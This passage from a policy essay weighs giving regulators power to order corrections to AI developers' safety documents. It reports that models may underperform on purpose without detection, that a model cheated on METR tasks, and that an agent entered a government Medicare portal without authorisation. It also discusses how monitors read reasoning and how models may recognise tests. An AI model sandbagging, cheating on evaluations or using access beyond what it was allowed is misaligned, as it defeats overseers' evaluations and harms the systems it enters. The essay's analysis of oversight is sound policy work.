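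These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide something. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, if a model can do badly on purpose without being detected, that is a serious problem for safety documents that use its failures as evidence. Even if the invented developer completed all 200 attempts, every one failed, and it published every record, this would be good evidence of safety only if the model was really trying to help.

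Monitors can also check a model's actions alone, such as the commands it runs. According to Forkast, this works better with Astra than it did with Sol. It is less useful for catching deliberate underperformance, because a half-hearted attempt may look just like an honest failure. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### How a counting rule changes the result

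Even if testers can see everything a model did, they still have to decide how to score it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated.

For example, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 40 honestly, fails 35 and cheats on 25. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 53% if the testers leave out those runs and 65% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

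There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A model that cheated hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating if it hadn't found a shortcut. If a developer's framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold on the lowest estimate and well above it on the other two. A system card that gave only the lowest estimate could be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the other two were well above the threshold.

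Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives a similar example. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, because the model might have been capable of the task. That seems prudent, since any error would overstate the danger. OpenAI disclosed the rule, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a purely technical decision. A competitor that counted refusals as failures would appear to have a less dangerous model.

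She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where developers must make such judgements. Developers would explain what they decided at each point and why, but the office wouldn't tell them what to decide. Officials could then see, for example, if one company stops its tests much earlier than the others.

Companies could fill in the list with standard phrases instead of useful answers. The office would also have to know which decisions are important, and new ones would appear as testing methods change. But it could start with a few specific questions, such as how the developer counted refusals and cheating and when it decided to stop testing. Where a rule is disputed, the office could ask for the results under each reasonable alternative, which METR provided for GPT-5.6 Sol.

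The list should also cover whether testers look at how an agent reached its answer. After the Medicare incident, Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, recommended this in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. If the agent had found the correct figure for skin medicines by breaking into the portal, it would have received full marks on a test scored only on the answer.

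### Which remedies would help?

| Remedy | Facts the developer keeps to itself | Facts the developer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted filing | Reveals what the developer has written down | Reveals nothing new |
| Staff-level access to a model | Lets officials check reported tests | May uncover new problems, unless the model recognises the tests |
| Resident evaluators | Can reveal failed tests and unwritten decisions | Add people who look for problems |
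| Whistleblower channels | Can expose deliberate concealment | Let staff pass on their doubts |
| Record-keeping | Preserves evidence for later requests | Lets the developer discover past incidents |
| Disclosure of test choices | Reveals how the developer counted results | Shows how uncertain the results are |

The EU already requires companies that signed its Code to file unredacted model reports, and it can demand staff-level access. That access lets evaluators do more than question a model and read its answers, which Vishwarupe and colleagues, citing earlier research, consider insufficient for a rigorous audit. Evaluators who have the model's weights can also study its internal computations, which might show that the model recognised a test even if it didn't write this down. But methods for interpreting these computations are still immature, and government testers could easily make the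 same mistakes as the company's testers.

According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. Like resident examiners at a bank, these teams could learn of problems early. But they couldn't read billions of training runs, so they would depend on the same monitoring software as the company's staff. In June they would very likely have missed the Medicare incident too.

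A whistleblower couldn't have reported the incident before August either, because apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about it. Employees can still tell an agency where they think the company's evidence is weak. Forkast reports that the researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams said publicly that they were deeply concerned that Astra's reasoning had become harder for monitors to follow. Staff with similar doubts about unreleased models may be unable to raise them publicly without revealing company secrets, so a confidential channel would be useful even when nobody has broken the law.

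Record-keeping is probably the most underrated of these remedies. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it still had records from almost two months earlier. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it might never have learned what its agent had done. According to Infobae, an Anthropic manager told parliament that after the Hugging Face attack the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Without such records, neither Anthropic nor an agency could have checked. Keeping customers' conversations longer would harm their privacy, but this objection hardly applies to records of a company's own training and tests.

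Records held by others also help. Services Australia examined its own logs to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

### The risk of sharing secrets

Each additional person or computer with access to a secret makes a leak more likely. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them inside the company, so it would have good reason to object to sending a copy to an agency.

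Governments also vary in how well they protect their systems. The Medicare portal was an old system that an AI agent could enter without a password. It isn't a fair measure of every agency, since intelligence services protect far more sensitive secrets. But an AI regulator might start with ordinary government computers and staff who have never handled such secrets.

The security risk depends mostly on what the agency receives. Telling an official that a company completed 20 of 200 attempts creates almost none. A detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a copy of the model's weights could be more dangerous still. An agency that only reviews documents rarely needs the weights. Officials could read very sensitive material at the company's offices without taking a copy, though this would make it harder to consult other experts.

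Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for research papers that make safety claims. Authors would publish their evidence if that is safe and show it to approved reviewers in confidence if it isn't. If even confidential review isn't feasible, they could describe the evidence but not use it to claim that a model is below a dangerous threshold. An agency could apply the same rule to system cards, which would give developers a reason to disclose their evidence.

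Tests for the most dangerous abilities may need to be the most secret. If a developer had an excellent test of whether a model can help with biological weapons but couldn't show it to anyone, it would have to drop a claim that might be true and well supported. A government laboratory with security-cleared biologists could review most such tests, so an agency should rarely have to accept that confidential review is impossible.

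## Arguments for and against a power to order changes

The argument for letting an agency order corrections to developers' safety documents has four premises:

1. Developers profit from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk.
2. Developers' safety documents contain faults that outsiders can find.
3. Publicity and liability do not reliably get those faults corrected.
4. An agency could get them corrected at an acceptable cost.

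If the third premise is false, the power is unnecessary, and if the fourth is false, it might do more harm than the faults it corrects.

### Who profits and who bears the risk

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, and the early release adds a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the extra profit. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Its shareholders would gain on average from the early release, even if a disaster led the courts to take everything the company had.

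The figures are invented, but a company has this incentive whenever it could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Companies do have other reasons to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

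Even so, Amodei doesn't think this is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

On 13 October, British MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But SCL, an association for technology lawyers, reported that they use different safety thresholds and that each decides whether its own models meet them. Former employees also described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial incentives that discourage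 staff from raising concerns.

The first premise therefore seems largely right. But it would equally support higher fines or compulsory insurance, so the case for having an agency review documents and order changes to them depends on the other premises.

### Can outsiders find the faults?

Outsiders have already found many faults in published documents, such as DeepMind's failure to define "severe harm" and the commitment to outside testing that xAI dropped without a clear explanation. Mowshowitz adds that risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain embarrassing or very alarming information.

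The second premise is fairly secure for missing information, vague terms and claims that go beyond the evidence. It fails for facts the developer hasn't discovered, as with OpenAI's unnoticed access to the Australian Medicare portal.

It is also unclear how often a bad document goes with a dangerous model. A company could write a careless system card for a harmless model, or a careful one for a model that later helps someone commit a serious crime. AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express, but they found them by attacking the models rather than by reading documents. Correcting documents is therefore at best a partial way to reduce risk.

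### Do publicity and liability already work?

AISI's experience also counts against the third premise. AISI can't compel companies to do anything, but Xander Davies, who leads its red team, says that companies try to fix the problems his team reports. If so, developers may not need orders to act on a government body's findings.

A company gains much more by fixing a weakness before criminals find it than by admitting that it cut its tests short. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety.

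The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. Cato argues that because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission could punish them for breaking those promises. The companies can choose their own auditors, which avoids the problems of government licensing. If something goes wrong, the audits would help courts distinguish negligence from an accident. Cato concedes that the accord doesn't settle when the government may intervene or on what grounds.

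Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written by a former US official before the Hugging Face attack, proposes relying on ordinary lawsuits to address harm and requiring large developers to disclose how they test models and reduce risks. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. Its author thinks courts are already holding AI companies responsible and that legislators should use the time to work out what else they want.

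Both proposals work best when somebody can see the fault or has suffered from it. The invented developer that cut its laboratory tests short wrote a misleading sentence, but that sentence injures no one who could sue for damages, at least until someone misuses the model. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate if it learned of the missing attempts, but if the company had never said how many it would make, there would be no promise to enforce. After a catastrophe like the one in the trillion-dollar example, the company couldn't pay for most of the damage.

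The third premise is therefore strong for hidden faults and for risks of rare, enormous harm, but weaker for embarrassing faults that everyone can see. OpenAI, for instance, added caveats to Astra's system card six days after release without being ordered to.

### What would the power cost?

Fist and colleagues offer three useful tests for a power to order changes. They want any new measure to impose little burden even if the feared risks never materialise, to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies and countries, and to avoid creating an apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

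An order to correct a document places a fairly light burden on the developer, because the model stays on the market and complying mostly takes staff time. However, a cautious company that publishes 200 pages gives officials more to object to than a rival that publishes ten. Unless the law required certain contents from everyone and penalised omissions at least as severely as mistakes, the agency would mostly order changes from the companies that disclose the most.

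The third test depends largely on who does the reviewing. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, compares a shortage of licensed reviewers to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and engineers whose designs fail never learn why. Such a shortage can keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. More reviewers, deadlines and written reasons would help, but they cost money.

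Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That is evidence about what is politically possible, and respondents presumably hadn't compared a two-week correction with a ten-month review. The fourth premise is plausible for a narrow power to correct documents, but much less certain for a power to hold back every model.

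### Expertise and independence

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, so an agency might miss serious faults and object to harmless ones. The best reply is that Britain has already assembled a capable team at AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

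AISI can keep this expertise only if it continues to see new models, which depends on the companies' goodwill. In a letter published in September, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The objection about expertise is therefore partly an argument for giving agencies a legal right of access.

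Even an agency with excellent staff can serve the interests of the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. Its officials may hope to work for a developer later, or may avoid conflict with developers whose cooperation they need. SCL reported that in 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI.

If a separate regulator gave the orders, AISI could stay on good terms with developers. But if the regulator relied on AISI's technical advice, AISI's reluctance to upset a developer could still influence those orders. Publishing each order, the company's reply and the agency's reasons, as the EPA does for chemical plants, would at least let outsiders notice if an agency became too friendly with developers.

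Large companies might also support regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. *National AI Rules* casts suspicion on OpenAI's lobbyists for backing parts of the FRONTIER Act, though it acknowledges that only very large developers would have to hire licensed verifiers. The suspicion is less convincing because the act does not impose the same duties on start-ups.

### False assurance and writing for the reviewer

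The Nimrod Review showed how a long and expensive safety case can make people less careful. Customers, and perhaps a developer's own managers, could similarly relax because an agency has reviewed a system card.

The danger that readers will take review for approval is greatest when an agency formally accepts a document. An agency that only orders corrections to specific faults doesn't claim that the rest of the document is sound. It could make this clearer by publishing what it did and didn't check, for example that it compared the test plan with the logs but didn't repeat the tests. Some readers would still take silence for approval, but journalists and customers could look up what the agency had checked.

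Mowshowitz worries that companies will write their safety documents to satisfy the reviewer. He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and use another "for real".

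The worry is reasonable, although this is a harsh reading of Anthropic's two documents, since a legal filing has to address subjects that a company's own policy may treat differently. An agency could respond by demanding the document that managers used when they approved the model, along with the original test plans and logs. To deceive the agency, a company would then have to falsify its working records, which is riskier than writing a polished summary because many employees have seen the originals.

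A power to order changes wouldn't make a company think carefully about risk. Mowshowitz argues that risk assessments are good to the extent that the people writing them accept the spirit of the exercise, and that if they don't, an outsider can at best notice. But noticing is more useful if the outsider can order a correction.

### Candour

If officials can use a developer's frank statements against it, its lawyers will advise it to make fewer. Suppose reporting a bad test result would cost a company $20 million in delays. If the fine for hiding the result is $100 million, the company saves money on average by hiding it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If the fine is $1 million, the maximum for a single violation in California, hiding the result is cheaper even if the company is certain to get caught, leaving aside lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

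Legislators can increase the penalties for hiding information or reduce the risks of reporting it, and Australia is considering both. The rapid review that followed the Medicare incident recommended criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and an offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The government accepted these recommendations and the proposed limits on how officials can use voluntary reports, but Piper Alderman points out that its announcement of the new AI rules doesn't mention the limits.

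Adopting the penalties alone would be a mistake. Staff who fear prosecution may stop writing down their doubts, which would leave the agency with little to review, whatever its legal powers. The best reply to this objection is to limit how voluntary reports can be used.

### Would approval weaken liability?

After an accident, a developer might argue in court that it took reasonable care because an agency had reviewed its safety documents and found them adequate. If judges accepted this argument, review could remove one of the incentives that already make companies careful.

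Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability and that regulation should add to existing liability. Mowshowitz agrees. A statute could say so in a sentence, although a jury might still be impressed that officials had accepted the company's safety case.

An order to correct a document could strengthen a victim's case. If an agency told a developer in March that its tests didn't support its claim about a particular harm, and the model caused that harm in June, the developer would struggle to argue that it hadn't been warned. Comments and deficiency findings create this kind of record, while an agency's acceptance of a document tends to create evidence in the company's favour.

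### Rules for an immature science

A rule written today might require tests that turn out to be useless. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that premature regulation, or even pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thinks research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks.

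Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies treat frameworks like early versions of software, adopting rough commitments and revising them often as problems appear. He asks critics to focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them.

This is an argument against ordering companies to use particular methods, but it also suggests a standard that an agency could enforce. The agency could order a developer to list the questions it can't yet answer, give a date for reviewing each one and explain any that it drops. The weakness of Karnofsky's approach is that software companies learn from failures they can survive, and lessons from a catastrophic failure would come too late.

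The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a similar disagreement over when Britain should create a regulator for frontier AI. One option is to wait for better standards and give ministers interim powers. The institute asks the government to publish a clear timetable if it waits, and the delays since then suggest why one would be useful. In January 2025 the government said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Twenty-two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

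### Moving development abroad

A developer could respond to strict rules by training its models elsewhere. A law that applies to sales avoids much of this problem. Australia's planned rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate there, wherever it trains its models.

The company might also stop selling in the country. This threat is more serious for Australia or Britain than for the United States, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the advanced models and could do without a smaller market. But few companies would leave a country because it ordered them to state how many tests they ran. A ten-month wait might make them leave, especially if they had to repeat it in several countries.

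Another concern is competition from foreign rivals. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he still thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to slow China by other means, including chip restrictions. Correcting a system card would barely reduce that lead.

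Open-weight models are harder to regulate because, as the Commons committee notes, they are difficult to control after release. A British regulator could order a Chinese developer to correct its documents, but it could do little if the developer ignored the order and British users had already downloaded the model. The committee wants international cooperation but says negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

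### Who supports which power?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not ask for power over developers' documents. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry develop practices that could later become formal standards. AISI depends on voluntary access, so it has good reason to take this position, whatever its staff think a regulator should do.

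Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants developers to disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts to assess how well companies manage those risks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he hopes other countries will agree to this at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Experts who only assess a company can comment on its risk management but can't order it to make changes.

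Two parliamentary committees want stronger oversight. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

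The committee's plan, as SCL describes it, doesn't include a specific power to order a developer to rewrite a document. But developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, and material changes to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a reassessment. If the invented developer couldn't produce evidence for its sentence about novices, the regulator would presumably tell it to finish the tests or withdraw the claim. The government doesn't have to adopt the committee's recommendations.

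Australia's government has gone further than Britain's by promising legislation. On 10 November it announced a regulator that would enforce mandatory duties with "significant penalties", with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent checks of their models. Piper Alderman's summary of the plan includes no power to order changes to a framework or stop a release, though either power could still appear in the bill. The government also hasn't yet defined what counts as a frontier AI company or a serious risk.

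OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Within a week, its lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed private verifiers. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers review by a government agency.

Amodei has moved towards supporting stronger government powers during 2026. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" but had seemed like all that was possible. In November he called for mandatory risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using one internally, or releases one. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release under clear procedures if the risk to society was unacceptable. Anthropic's draft bill from June had required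 a court order to block a release.

He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successor. The agency could extend this period. Customers could use the model in the meantime, so officials would have time to read its safety documents without delaying its release. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait, which is probably too short for much outside review.

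Some politicians consider all of this inadequate. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. At the other extreme, Cato and Hyperdimensional would rely on disclosure, promises and the courts.

Very few of these people ask specifically for a power to order corrections. Most proposals go straight from assessing a developer's claims to restricting its models. This may be partly because a stop order is easier to explain to voters, but such an order would be an excessive response to a missing number in a system card.

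Democrats will take control of both houses of the US Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers might win that much support, but he doesn't mention orders to revise documents.

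### Comparing four designs

Reviewers will make mistakes under any system of review, but the consequences depend on how the system is designed. Suppose an agency reads 60 safety documents a year, 12 of which have serious faults. If it finds nine of the 12 and wrongly objects to five of the 48 sound documents, five of its 14 objections are mistaken.

If the agency only publishes comments, a mistake means the developer has to write a reply and perhaps face some bad publicity. If the agency can order revisions, a mistaken order forces the developer to appeal or make a pointless change. If models can't be released until the agency accepts their documents, five models stay off the market for no good reason, and three faulty documents receive official approval. Private verifiers could make the same mistakes, with the same consequences if their approval were compulsory.

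| Design | What it needs to work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Published comments with a duty to reply | Full documents and test records, freedom to publish, a deadline for the reply | The developer replies and changes nothing |
| Binding revision | A legal standard for documents, deadlines for both sides, a quick appeal, adequate fines | The document is accurate but the model is dangerous |
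| Acceptance before release | A limit on acceptable risk, many experts, early access, protection from political pressure | The model does harm during training, or officials accept a weak argument |
| Licensed private verifiers | Enough qualified firms, independence from the client, reports to the state, an agency that can act on them | Verifiers please their clients, or a shortage delays everyone |

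**Comments** are the easiest to introduce because the agency doesn't need a legal definition of a good safety document. They are more useful than ordinary criticism if the developer must reply. The invented developer would then have to explain publicly why it stopped after 20 attempts, and it could be penalized for lying. But it could also reply that 20 attempts are enough and leave the sentence unchanged.

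With **binding revision**, the agency could require the number and reject a claim that the tests don't support. It would need fewer experts if it limited its orders to matters that officials can check against records. The fine for refusing an order would have to exceed what the company gains by refusing, and a fixed maximum of $1 million probably wouldn't be enough for a frontier developer. The agency should publish the original and revised versions and require a reason for each weakened commitment, to stop companies from answering every order with vaguer language.

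Before an agency can use **acceptance** properly, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commons committee gives this decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament, with AISI providing technical evidence and a regulator enforcing the result. That seems right, because engineers cannot decide for everyone else whether society should accept a one in a million chance of disaster. But until ministers set a limit, the regulator's staff would have to invent one, and developers would have good grounds to complain.

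The case for acceptance is strongest for open-weight models. If officials find a serious fault in the safety case for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, they can still order the developer to add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, neither order would recover the copies. The committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap in British law.

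Using **licensed private verifiers** would change who reviews the documents. Their findings could still lead to a comment, an order or a refusal, depending on the agency's powers. Verifiers could add expertise quickly, but one that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. California's 2026 verifier laws have not yet solved this problem.

The number of verifiers also matters. A developer might wait months for an appointment if there are only two or three, but could look for the most lenient one if there are many. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office examine capacity, barriers to entry and independence in the verifier market every year. This would reveal a shortage but not end it, so the agency should also be able to assign a verifier to a developer or do the review itself.
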